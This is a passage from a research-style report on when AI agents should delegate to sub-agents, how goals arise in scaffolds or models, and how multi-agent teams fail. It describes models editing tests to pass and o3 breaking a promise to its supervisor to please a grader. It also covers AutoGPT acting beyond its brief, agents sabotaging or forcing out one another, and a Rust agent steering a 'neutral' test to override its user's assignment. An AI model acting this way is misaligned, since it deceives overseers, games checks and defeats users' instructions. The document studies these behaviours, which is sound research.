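The December 2025 preprint covered only the first 180 configurations, and its statistical model explained 51.3% of the variation in scores on held-out data. With all 260 configurations, the figure fell to 37.3%, or 41.3% with a measure of ability based on the benchmarks themselves. The claim that teams suffer most on tasks with many tools also became weaker, as the standardised coefficient for this effect went from −0.330 to −0.096.

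A much simpler model that used only general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0%. The coordination measures and other additions improved the prediction by little more than one percentage point, far less than the results varied between test splits. But Kim and colleagues' full model picked the best arrangement in 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% using ability alone.

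The emphasis also changed. In January, Kim and Liu wrote that smarter models "accelerate" the need for teams, provided the teams are arranged well. The title of the journal version suggests instead that models can become capable enough not to need teams.

### Rebuilding SQLite

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tested much larger teams. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026), the company's account of its own product, reports that swarms of agents rebuilt the database program SQLite in Rust, working only from 835 pages of documentation. Planner agents divided the job and delegated the pieces to worker agents, which wrote all the code and did no planning. Cursor then graded the result with a set of database tests it had not told the agents about.

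The experiment compared a new swarm with an older one, using the same models and time limit. After four hours, the new swarm passed 73–85% of the tests, depending on the models, and the old one passed 11–77%. All four versions of the new swarm later passed every test. The difference between the swarms was clearest when they used only xAI's Grok 4.5.

| Grok 4.5 runs | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
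| Conflicting edits | Over 70,000 in under two hours | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54 | 9 |

The old swarm saved changes about 70 times as fast as the new one, but much of this activity came from agents interfering with one another's work. Planners that didn't know about one another also designed the same component more than once, leaving the program with three separate SQL packages. With Claude Fable 5 as planner, both swarms eventually passed every test, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908.

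Most of the difference in cost came from the workers. When GPT-5.5 filled both roles, the run cost $10,565, including $9,373 for workers. When Claude Opus 4.8 planned and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 wrote the code, the run cost $1,339, including $411 for workers. The planners cost similar amounts, about $1,200 and $900. With the newer Fable 5 as planner and Composer as the worker model, the run cost $2,234, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. Fable 5 itself cost slightly less than Opus 4.8, but its workers used several times as many tokens.

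Lin argues that single agents drift on long tasks because they must keep both the overall goal and the details of the current step in one context. He suspects that separating the two helps a swarm more than working in parallel does. This is plausible, but the experiment compared one swarm with another, so it can't confirm this. Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 as single agents. It graded those runs only informally and drew no conclusions about their quality, though Lin expects both models to do well.

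### Seventy planted bugs

In October 2026, Anthropic compared a single agent with a *dynamic workflow*, a feature it was adding to its platform for hosted agents. In a dynamic workflow, an agent writes a program that runs many other agents in phases and combines their results. Anthropic planted 70 bugs in 116,000 lines of code. A single agent found between 14 and 27 of them per run, while the workflow consistently found 66, according to *Claude 管理智能体新增动态工作流* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews.

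The gap is large, but neither 杨 nor Le Fil IA's *Claude d'Anthropic peut désormais orchestrer jusqu'à 1 000 agents IA en parallèle* (2026) mentions an equal budget. Suppose a single agent finds a random 20 of the 70 bugs each time. If a program combined the results of n separate runs, the expected number of different bugs would be

$$70\left(1-\left(\tfrac{50}{70}\right)^n\right)$$

Nine runs would find about 67 bugs. Real runs would find fewer, because some bugs are harder than others and most runs would miss the same ones. Still, repeated attempts could account for much of the gap. The two reports also don't give the number of false alarms, and an agent can find more real bugs by reporting everything that looks suspicious.

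A workflow can also use extra computation more effectively than simple repetition does. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes agents that approach a problem from independent angles while others try to refute what they find. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* describes a program that keeps starting agents until they find nothing new, which addresses the problem of a single agent stopping too early.

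A run of Claude's dynamic workflows can start up to 1,000 agents in total, but only 64 can work at the same time, according to Anthropic documentation cited in 林 (2026), *Claude動態工作流進入beta，AI分工費用怎麼算？*. News reports of the launch instead described up to 1,000 agents working in parallel. Anthropic charges for every agent's tokens.

### Advice to use fewer sub-agents

Less than two weeks after the launch, Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advised companies to consider moving many of their sub-agents' jobs back into one main agent. The advice was mainly about systems in which one component classifies a request, another plans the response, and a specialist for each subject carries it out. Companies often build these because each department makes its own agent, so the system copies the organisation chart.

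Suppose a customer asks to change a delivery address, then asks whether returning one item would affect a discount. Separate agents for deliveries, returns and discounts would each need a brief on the conversation so far, but a single agent already has it in its context. When the question about returns comes up, the agent can load the company's instructions as a *skill*. A skill is a package of instructions and tools that stays out of the context until the agent needs it, so the context remains fairly short without a handoff.

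In Anthropic's comparisons across several companies, a single agent with skills frequently did better than a team of sub-agents or one long prompt that covered everything. It was often faster and cheaper too. One company's dozen specialist sub-agents slowed replies and made it hard to keep a consistent tone. Anthropic says newer models no longer need much of this structure. Its evidence comes from its own customers, but it charges by the token, so advice to use fewer agents goes against its immediate interest.

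Anthropic still recommends sub-agents when an overfull context measurably lowers performance, when tasks can run in parallel in contexts that can be discarded afterwards, or when one agent struggles with conflicting instructions or too many tools. It also considers them useful for checking work and limiting each agent's permissions.

The same distinction appears in its guide to workflows, as described in Digital Matters' *Dynamic Workflows in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). In one example, an agent that reviews contracts handles one or two contracts by itself but starts a workflow if it receives more than a few.

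### How the findings fit together

Several things favoured the team in Anthropic's bug-finding test. Searching a large program for bugs divides easily, because an agent can usually inspect one part without knowing everything about the others. Single agents found at most 39% of the planted bugs, which is below Kim and colleagues' threshold, and the test doesn't seem to have limited the team to a single agent's budget. A customer conversation suits a single agent better, because each reply depends on earlier ones, a current model can often handle the whole exchange, and the customer is waiting.

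Sub-agents can do better or worse than a single agent at writing software, depending on how they divide the work. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that leading coding agents lost nearly half their capability when two of them shared a job. In Cursor's experiment, agents did badly when they designed overlapping parts or edited the same files, and much better once the new swarm reduced those conflicts.

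Mathematical proofs written for a computer to check suit large teams especially well. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Such a proof can be divided into smaller, exactly stated results, each of which a program can check. An agent can then build on another's result without knowing how it was proved, so the handoff loses very little that matters.

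Stronger models make delegation less necessary for some tasks and more effective for others. As single agents improve, more everyday tasks pass the point beyond which a team is no longer worthwhile. But stronger models may also write better briefs and divide work more sensibly. For example, GPT-5 improved when it could call itself recursively, while Qwen3-Coder did worse. The models Kim and colleagues tested are now at least a generation old, so the threshold they found may not hold for current models. People also give newer models larger tasks.

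A team of sub-agents that uses six times the computation may still be worthwhile if a missed bug would be expensive or a deadline is close. If cost matters more, the team should first beat a single agent that has the same budget and can make several attempts.

| | Delegate when | Use one agent when |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Parts can proceed separately | Each step depends on the last |
| Handoffs | A short report contains what others need | The parts share many details |
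| Amount of material | One context can't handle it well | It fits comfortably in one context |
| Single agent's success | Low, even with an equal budget | Already above roughly 45%, unless the task divides very well |
| Checking | A test or another agent can check each part | Nothing would catch a sub-agent's mistake |
| Budget | Speed or thoroughness justifies the extra tokens | Low cost or a quick reply matters more |

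## Where does the goal lie, in the scaffold or in the model?

A sub-agent gets its task from a brief, but the same brief can lead to different behaviour in different models. Suppose an orchestrator tells a sub-agent to "make the tests pass" for a program that counts the nights between two dates. The program returns 4 where a test expects 3. The sub-agent can make the tests pass either by repairing the program or by changing the 3 to a 4 in the test file.

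The table gives three places where the goal behind the choice might lie, and a way to check each one.

| Source of the goal | Why the sub-agent might edit the test | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The brief asks only for passing tests | Add "repair the program and leave the tests alone" |
| The persona | The model is writing the part of a programmer who cuts corners | Keep the brief but describe a careful engineer |
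| A disposition left by training | Training rewarded passing tests, however the model did it | Keep the prompt but make the model believe that the tests no longer affect its score |

More than one of these can matter at once. A careful engineer would take the brief to mean "repair the program", although that isn't written in it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes two models that learned to alter test files. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained both by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, rewarding any solution that passed the unit tests.

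### The simulator and its characters

A model trained only to predict text can write a detective who wants to solve a murder and a murderer who wants to get away with it, without sharing either aim. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) lists the pseudonymous writer janus among the people who developed this idea. Janus calls the model a *simulator* and the characters *simulacra*. The simulator is like the laws of physics, which determine how a fox and a rabbit move without favouring either.

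On this view, it is a mistake to infer a model's goals from what its characters want. A very capable model can write a foolish character, and one prompt can produce two characters with opposite aims. In training, the model predicts the next token of text that already exists, so its output has no effect on what it sees next. Training on prediction therefore also gives it no incentive to steer events, whether by making the world more predictable or by preventing people from switching it off.

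Whether a pure simulator edits the test would depend on what kind of document the prompt resembles. It would probably continue a careful team's work log by fixing the code, but it might continue a joke about lazy programmers by editing the test.

Reinforcement learning weakens this argument, because it rewards a model for the results of what it writes. For example, a chess network trained to imitate grandmasters will reproduce their typical mistakes, while one trained to win will avoid them if it can. Current agents have had both kinds of training, so the question is how much they still behave like simulators.

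### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues argue that a model learns to simulate many personas during pre-training, when it only predicts text, and that later training, called post-training, narrows down the character of one persona, the Assistant. The model writes the Assistant's lines in conversations with users. To predict what an AI assistant will do, they recommend asking what this character would do.

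*The Persona Selection Model* describes post-training as a way of updating hypotheses about the Assistant. If h is a hypothesis about its character, and training reinforces the output y in response to the input x, the update resembles Bayes' rule:

$$P(h\mid x,y)\propto P(h)\,P(y\mid x,h)$$

Suppose a model starts with a 90% probability that the Assistant is a careful engineer and 10% that it cuts corners. The careful engineer would edit a test 2% of the time and the corner-cutter 60%. If training reinforces one edited test, the probability of the corner-cutter rises to

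$$\frac{0.1\times0.6}{0.1\times0.6+0.9\times0.02}\approx77\%$$

Now suppose the prompt had included an explicit instruction to edit the test, and either character would have complied 95% of the time. The same output would not help identify which character the Assistant is, so the probability would stay at 10%.

Training a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a desire to harm people, even in conversations that have nothing to do with code. This broader change doesn't occur when the training prompts ask for insecure code, even though the code is the same, which is hard to explain if the model learns only a coding habit. Researchers also found a feature inside GPT-4o that strengthened the harmful behaviour when they turned it up and suppressed it when they turned it down. The same feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text.

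Anthropic's *The Assistant Axis* reports that, in all three models tested, the main axis along which personas differed internally was how much they resembled the Assistant. Marks and colleagues add that the same axis exists in models before post-training, where it seems to represent helpful human characters. But they warn that features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers could find mostly inherited features even if post-training had added many others.

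### How much the persona explains

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's character fully explains an AI assistant's behaviour. At one end of the range of views they describe, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other end, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off.

An intermediate case is a *router*, a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to use. Suppose a company trains a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model usually writes as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025. When asked about those Olympics, it switches to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Bob truthfully says he doesn't know, so neither character lies, but the system still deceives the user. Studying Alice's and Bob's values would not reveal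 the deception.

One experiment shows the Assistant's preferences can affect text outside its own lines. Marks and colleagues wrote an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin. If it landed heads, the Assistant would solve a dice problem, and if tails, it would write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's message, and it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over 50 variations, including ones with the sides swapped, the model favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer. The pre-trained model it came from typically gave each side about 50%.

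Claude Sonnet 4.5 is therefore not a neutral predictor of text. But the result has several possible explanations. The model could have preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits could be carrying over to other characters.

Marks and colleagues expect post-training to grow, which could make personas a poorer guide to a model's behaviour. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without personas, as it did in networks that learned chess and Go from scratch. Marks and colleagues say the persona account didn't seem to become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is an impression rather than a measurement.

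### One character many times over, or several?

*The Persona Selection Model* holds that post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants, which the context narrows further, rather than a single coherent character. Twenty sub-agents built from one model and given the same brief are then like twenty performances of one role, with some variation between them. Different briefs can produce more distinct characters, but the difference may be small, because most sub-agents have jobs similar to evaluator or analyst, roles that Anthropic's study found to be close to the Assistant. Roles such as ghost and hermit were far from it.

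A sub-agent's character can also change as it works. According to *The Assistant Axis*, movement away from the Assistant end of the axis predicts "persona drift", in which a model starts behaving in harmful or bizarre ways that are out of character. A new sub-agent starts with a fresh context, so it wouldn't inherit drift from another agent's long conversation unless the brief passed it on.

If the goal instead lies in a disposition of the underlying model, every sub-agent has it, whatever its role. This matters when one copy checks another. Suppose sub-agents edit tests on 10% of tasks, and a reviewer from the same model approves an edit only when it would have made one itself. If each context independently produces a careful or careless character, an edit gets past the reviewer on 1% of tasks. If the disposition depends on the task, so that one task in ten triggers it in every copy, an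 edit gets past on 10%. Real systems probably fall somewhere between the two.

### The safety case for goals in ordinary language

Some writers have seen the scaffold as a way to make AI safer, because it lets people state a goal in words. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, make this case for what they call *language agents*, whose beliefs, goals and plans are stored as sentences. Their argument has six steps:

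1. The risk that people lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on how hard it is to make such a system safe.
2. Much of the difficulty has three causes. A reward function may not capture what its designers want, a system may learn a goal that fits its training but not new situations, and people may be unable to understand its decisions.
3. A language agent's goal is a sentence, and its scaffold makes the model plan from that sentence.
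4. The model has enough common sense to interpret the goal in new situations and to distinguish it from the means of achieving it.
5. People can read the agent's goals and plans, and can disable it if these are dangerous.
6. AGI could be a language agent, and developers have commercial reasons to build it that way.

"Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe" concludes that language agents reduce this risk greatly. In one of its examples, designers wanted a robot to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to turn the brick upside down. A language agent could be told to put the red bricks on the blue ones. In another example, a system trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys when it already had more than enough. A language model can work out that spare keys are useless without chests.

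Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from Joe Carlsmith's estimate that AGI would lead to a catastrophic loss of control with a probability of about 10%:

$$0.4\times0.65\times0.4\times0.95\approx0.10$$

The four numbers are the chances that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, that some systems then seek power, that they permanently disempower humanity, and that this is a catastrophe. Each of the last three is conditional on the earlier claims being true. Dividing the first and third by ten and halving the second lowers the overall risk to about 0.05%. More modest reductions lower it to 1.9%. The risk falls by a factor of 200 or five, depending on which of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's illustrative sets of reductions we use. The calculation shows how much the argument could matter but doesn't support its premises.

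The argument doesn't require language agents to have real beliefs or desires, only to behave as if they did. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, as Kirk-Giannini stressed in a reply to a critic.

In *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, Seth Herd makes a related case about *cognitive architectures*, systems with separate parts for functions such as memory, planning and action. His version has a language model at its centre, and the scaffold keeps prompting the model to write the words of a character with the user's goals. Herd accepts the picture of a shoggoth in a mask but says that "it is the mask that talks and wields the tools". He expects the whole system to keep following the written goals as long as the central model has none of its own.

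Herd would write ethical goals next to the practical ones, including a goal of accepting human correction. The system would check its plans against all of them and ask for human inspection if a plan might break one. He thinks developers would accept this because an agent that can't stick to its goals isn't useful to them either. But he expects wandering trains of thought and errors of judgement, and doesn't claim that written goals will stay stable. He notes in a footnote that a system with the goal of never changing its goals has a reason to stop users from inspecting and changing them.

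### Misread words and edited prompts

Step 4 assumes that a model takes words to mean what people mean by them, but there are strange exceptions. In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found strings of text that made some GPT-3 models behave unpredictably, though later models didn't react to the same strings. Ordinary ambiguity is a more lasting problem. The tax lawyer Dan Neidle reported that he asked AutoGPT to find people advertising tax avoidance schemes, without saying whether to report them, and that it then tried to alert the UK tax authority.

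Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can reply that a sentence conveys far more of what people want than a reward for the height of a brick. People can add limits in ordinary language, and another model can check each plan before the agent acts. This is a good answer when the agent has misunderstood the instruction, but not when it understands the instruction and does something else.

An agent that can edit its own prompts can change a goal written in them much more easily than it could change its weights, and it may do so by accident. Suppose it rewrites its instructions after every job, and each rewrite has a 99% chance of keeping the rule against editing tests. After 50 rewrites, there is only about a 60% chance that the rule is still there.

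The scaffold can prevent this by storing the original goal where the agent can't edit it and pasting it into every context. But Herd notes that an agent can come to interpret a fixed sentence differently as it learns. An orchestrator also has to translate the goal into briefs, which can leave out a rule from the original.

The most serious objection is that the model might have aims of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the model inside a language agent doesn't know that its output controls an agent, so it has no reason to mislead. The model's weights don't change while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long-term plan only by storing it in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

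The first part of this reply is out of date. Developers now train models to use tools and start sub-agents, and the prompts often describe the scaffold. The point about memory still holds for a plan carried out over many calls. But a model disposed to act the same way in every context doesn't need a stored plan. For example, each sub-agent could edit its own tests without leaving a message for the others.

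Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also contrasted language agents with systems trained by reinforcement learning, but today's language agents are usually both. Even when a developer writes the goal in plain English, the model may have learned from a badly designed reward, so the problem in the Lego example can recur.

### Aims that no prompt states

Højmark and colleagues tested whether this happens. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's output, for example during training. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards helpfulness, a model whose goal is to please its grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to help its users.

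Simply describing the grader's preferences in a prompt doesn't solve this, because a model may recognise the test. One model sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead changed what the model believed:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, set in a world where the grader prefers one harmless coding style and users prefer the opposite.
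2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents.
3. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and counted how often each used the style.

The documents described only what the grader and users preferred, not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Giving users the opposite preference was also important, because a helpful model that read only about the grader's preference might have assumed that users shared it.

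Let p be how often the first copy uses the style that it believes the grader prefers. Let q be how often the second copy uses that same style, although it believes the grader prefers the opposite. The measure is

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A positive result means the model agrees with the grader. Using log odds keeps the measure sensitive when a style is already very common or very rare.

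Højmark and colleagues applied this to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Its choices changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results on the other two were mixed.

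They then tested honesty instead of coding style. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but can complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

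The late model broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so the documents didn't make it more dishonest. It became honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but hardly changed when it believed that only OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In a second test, about falsifying reports, the gap was also much larger late in training.

In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, the late model recalled that leadership would object to a broken promise. It then reasoned that the grader would run the unit tests, made the promise and broke it. It had understood what its developers wanted, so the common sense in step 4 of the safety argument didn't help.

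Results from Redwood's two models connect this to the sub-agent that edits tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model's choice of coding style shifted towards the grader's preference. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average shift was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the version that had learned to alter test files. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so the training seems to have left the models with a broader tendency to please graders, as well as the habit of altering tests.

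The evidence for an increase during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The models had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 behaves. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways nobody checked. Differences between the documents could make the grader seem more persuasive than users, but they can't explain why the effect grew, because every stage used the same documents. To test their method, Højmark and colleagues also trained models to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, but on three of the four sets of tasks it measured a slight preference for the grader in the model trained to please users.

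These results don't show whether the goal belongs to a persona or to something beneath it. Reinforcement learning could have turned the Assistant into a character who wants high marks, or created a tendency that belongs to no character. In either case, an orchestrator could write a faultless brief and still get a sub-agent with a goal that isn't in it.

A scaffold can prevent the edit by making the test file read-only, whether the goal comes from the scaffold or the model. But a sub-agent whose only goal is to make the tests pass could still write a program that recognises the dates in the tests and returns the expected answers. To catch that, the orchestrator needs to try the program on dates the sub-agent was not given.

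## What goes wrong when agents share a task?

A team of agents can fail even if none of them has a goal of its own. In the Leeds example, the orchestrator might omit the need for step-free access from a brief. The room sub-agent might read the rule against outside caterers but not report it. If every agent runs on the same model, they might all assume that the quoted prices include tax. And if another organiser's agent has instructions to book the same hall for the same day, at least one of the two must fail.

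### Counting the failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures in 1,642 records of runs from seven multi-agent systems into 14 kinds, in three groups. The table shows the most relevant kinds in each group. The percentages are shares of all the failures found, and one run can contain several failures.

| Group | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
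| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), disobeying the task's instructions (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Verification | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping early (6.2%) |

Many of these failures aren't specific to teams, since a single agent can also repeat steps or stop early. Disobeyed instructions and drift, both ways of losing the goal, make up 19.2% of the failures. Unasked questions, ignored messages and withheld information make up just under 10%. Withheld information alone is less than 1%, but someone reading a record can only notice it by knowing which agent had the information. The list has no entry for copies of the same model making the same mistake, or for users whose instructions conflict. Each record covers one team working on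 one task, so a reader would have to compare many records to notice a habit that copies share.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 7,300 tasks with open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters and analysed 3,211 group discussions that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. In 94.9% of these, the group failed to correct a mistake, and in 83.4% it went wrong in reaching agreement, for example by agreeing too early.

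The 94.9% is not very surprising, because a discussion that ends with a wrong answer nearly always contains an uncorrected mistake. A more informative comparison is with 500 successful discussions, 91.2% of which also contained at least one error. Errors of reasoning were equally common in failed and successful discussions, at 35%. The largest difference was that the group kept a wrong understanding of the question in 60% of failed discussions and 8% of successful ones. When most agents started with a wrong answer, the group ended with the right one only about a third of the time.

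Neither set of percentages is likely to hold for a different system. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) still treats the 2025 list as the reference catalogue, but argues that each system needs a list drawn from its own records, because no general list accounts for that system's tools, roles and subject.

### Briefs that change the task

An orchestrator can distort a task as well as omit parts of it. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) gave four models questions with several independent parts, such as the release years of five titles. Either a single agent searched the web, or an orchestrator without web access had to delegate each part to a sub-agent that could search.

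The single agents and the teams both averaged 77% accuracy on facts old enough to be in the models' training data. On newer facts, the single agents scored 75% and the teams 66%, although the teams could run up to twice as many searches. When the orchestrator could choose whether to delegate, the score was 64%.

One request included *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel. GPT-5, acting as orchestrator, asked a sub-agent for the release year of the song "The Night We Met" by Lord Huron. The sub-agent correctly answered 2015, so the user got the wrong year. The requests listed titles without saying that they were books, which made some guessing hard to avoid. When GPT-5 told a sub-agent what kind of work a title was, it was right 76–93% of the time for older books but only 4–6% of the time for new ones.

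A single agent can also guess wrongly, but its context includes its search results and the fact that it guessed, while a sub-agent has only the brief. In its brief, GPT-5 described *The Calamity Club*, another 2026 novel, as a film. The book appeared three times in the sub-agent's search results, but the sub-agent still answered 1913.

Simple omissions are easier to measure. In Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues' *AppSci-Bench* (2026), models build software agents for simulated businesses. An orchestrator interviews the client and then writes instructions for a coding sub-agent. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the instructions left out the exact names of the data fields that the program had to read and write. Among programs for reviewing documents, the affected ones averaged a score of 0.18 and the rest averaged 0.44. Part of that gap may be due to differences between the models, since the strongest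 ones rarely made this mistake.

An orchestrator also can't pass on what it hasn't worked out yet (*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, 2026). The study graded agents' handover notes against the known rules of small artificial worlds, and doesn't claim that as much would be lost in real work.

The damage from a bad brief depends on whether anyone notices it. In *OrchestraBench* (2026), the average reach of an unnoticed error rose from 0.93 to 4.67 as the chain grew from three agents to seven. Tool failures that produced a visible error didn't spread.

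### Facts that stay with one agent

Information gets lost when sub-agents report back to the orchestrator. In the web searches that Stojanovska and colleagues studied, some sites blocked agents from opening pages. Single agents still answered 73% of the affected questions correctly, while teams that had to delegate answered 54% correctly. In one case, an orchestrator kept telling sub-agents to use the World Bank's website because none of them reported that the site had blocked them. Missing reports may not explain the whole difference in accuracy, because distorted briefs probably also affected some of these questions.

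Facts can also go missing in a group without an orchestrator. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tests this with a method from social psychology called a *hidden profile*. Every member knows the same few facts, which favour a wrong choice. Each member also knows something the others don't, and the right choice becomes clear only when the group combines these private facts.

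In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate a town. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has supplies, that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also knows one of these facts:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
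- A fire has blocked the supply truck.

No single fact is enough to answer the question. The first two mean that the bridge will probably flood, and the last two mean that the tunnel may be blocked. North Hill is the right choice because it also has a road. An agent that knows only the height of the river has little reason to think the others need to know it.

On 65 tasks of this kind, groups averaged 30.1% accuracy across 15 models, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. With GPT-4.1, discussion helped larger groups less, raising accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. People had the same difficulty on three of the tasks, where human groups reached 38.5% accuracy after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start.

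Not all newer models have overcome this. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates, in 400 discussions per model. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models 17–36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Choosing at random would have been right 50% of the time, so for most models the discussion led the group towards the wrong option, which the shared facts favoured.

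Both experiments show that a group can hold all the necessary facts and still fail to use them. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary work, because the shared facts in both were deliberately misleading.

Telling agents to give more weight to a claim that only one of them makes could make them easier to deceive. Anthropic also had an agent choose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. A general instruction to be more or less trusting can't make an agent both believe the one colleague who knows about the dam and doubt the one source that lies.

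### Working together or apart

In one of Anthropic's tests of larger teams, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, but all received the same prompt and could use a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, other agents searched assigned parts of the code without communicating.

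With Claude Mythos Preview, the team of agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the team's finds were outside the core directories where Anthropic told the separate agents to look. Inside those directories, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. The team's agents could both communicate and choose where to search, so the experiment can't show how much communication itself contributed.

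The team found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. Some agents in the team built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which may explain why the two sets of flaws differed so much.

In this search, one agent's oversight didn't damage another's work. Building a program together is harder because the parts depend on one another. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours creating a text-based fantasy game for the web. The agents proposed changes to a shared codebase, and each change had to be merged before it took effect.

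In teams of 80, agents running the older models merged few of the changes they proposed (876 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 980 for Opus 4.6), often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but the typical agent worked almost entirely on its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes. None of the teams produced a good game. The games ran at unplayable speeds and had baffling controls.

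### Copies that make the same choice

When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time in an early version of the game experiment, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a shared code store) called "mvp-game-loop". Identical branch names cause confusion. In another experiment, agents could build anything impressive, and more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents working on similar projects ran into similar problems that they could have warned one another about.

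Agents with the same model, similar instructions and similar tools tend to act alike, so many can make the same mistake at once. Suppose each of 30 agents has a 10% chance of overloading a shared service. On average, three will do so. If they act independently, the chance that 15 or more do so together is about one in 28 million. If they all make the same choice, the chance is one in ten. In one of Anthropic's runs, agents that could coordinate only through a job queue sent it 2.4 million requests, and it accepted 117.

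Pitre and colleagues found that teams built from one model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams, but more often failed to correct mistakes. Mixing models is therefore not a clear improvement. In the debates that Ferreira and colleagues studied, mixed teams did worse than a simple vote among the same models. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and come from different developers.

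### One program, three languages

In all these cases, the agents had the same task. Anthropic also tested agents with incompatible instructions. It told three copies of a model to translate the same working program, each into a different programming language. None of the copies knew about the others at the start. Anthropic ran this test 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

With every model, the agents soon concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another. Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes: force, where one agent shut the others out; passivity, where all but one gave up; truce, where all three agreed on a way to stop; and no settlement.

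| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 98% in a truce |
| Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all |

The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with the two Mythos models, one agent first won by force, then gave up its advantage and agreed to a truce. Anthropic notes that more capable models can also act forcefully more quickly, so capability alone doesn't make agents cooperate.

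A truce can also lead an agent to drop its user's instruction. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to compare the three versions and keep the one that performed best. The Rust agent looked for a test that seemed neutral but would probably favor Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and gave up their own assignments. This ended the damage, but no person had chosen Rust. In other truces, the agents cleaned up, explained the conflict and asked a person to settle it.

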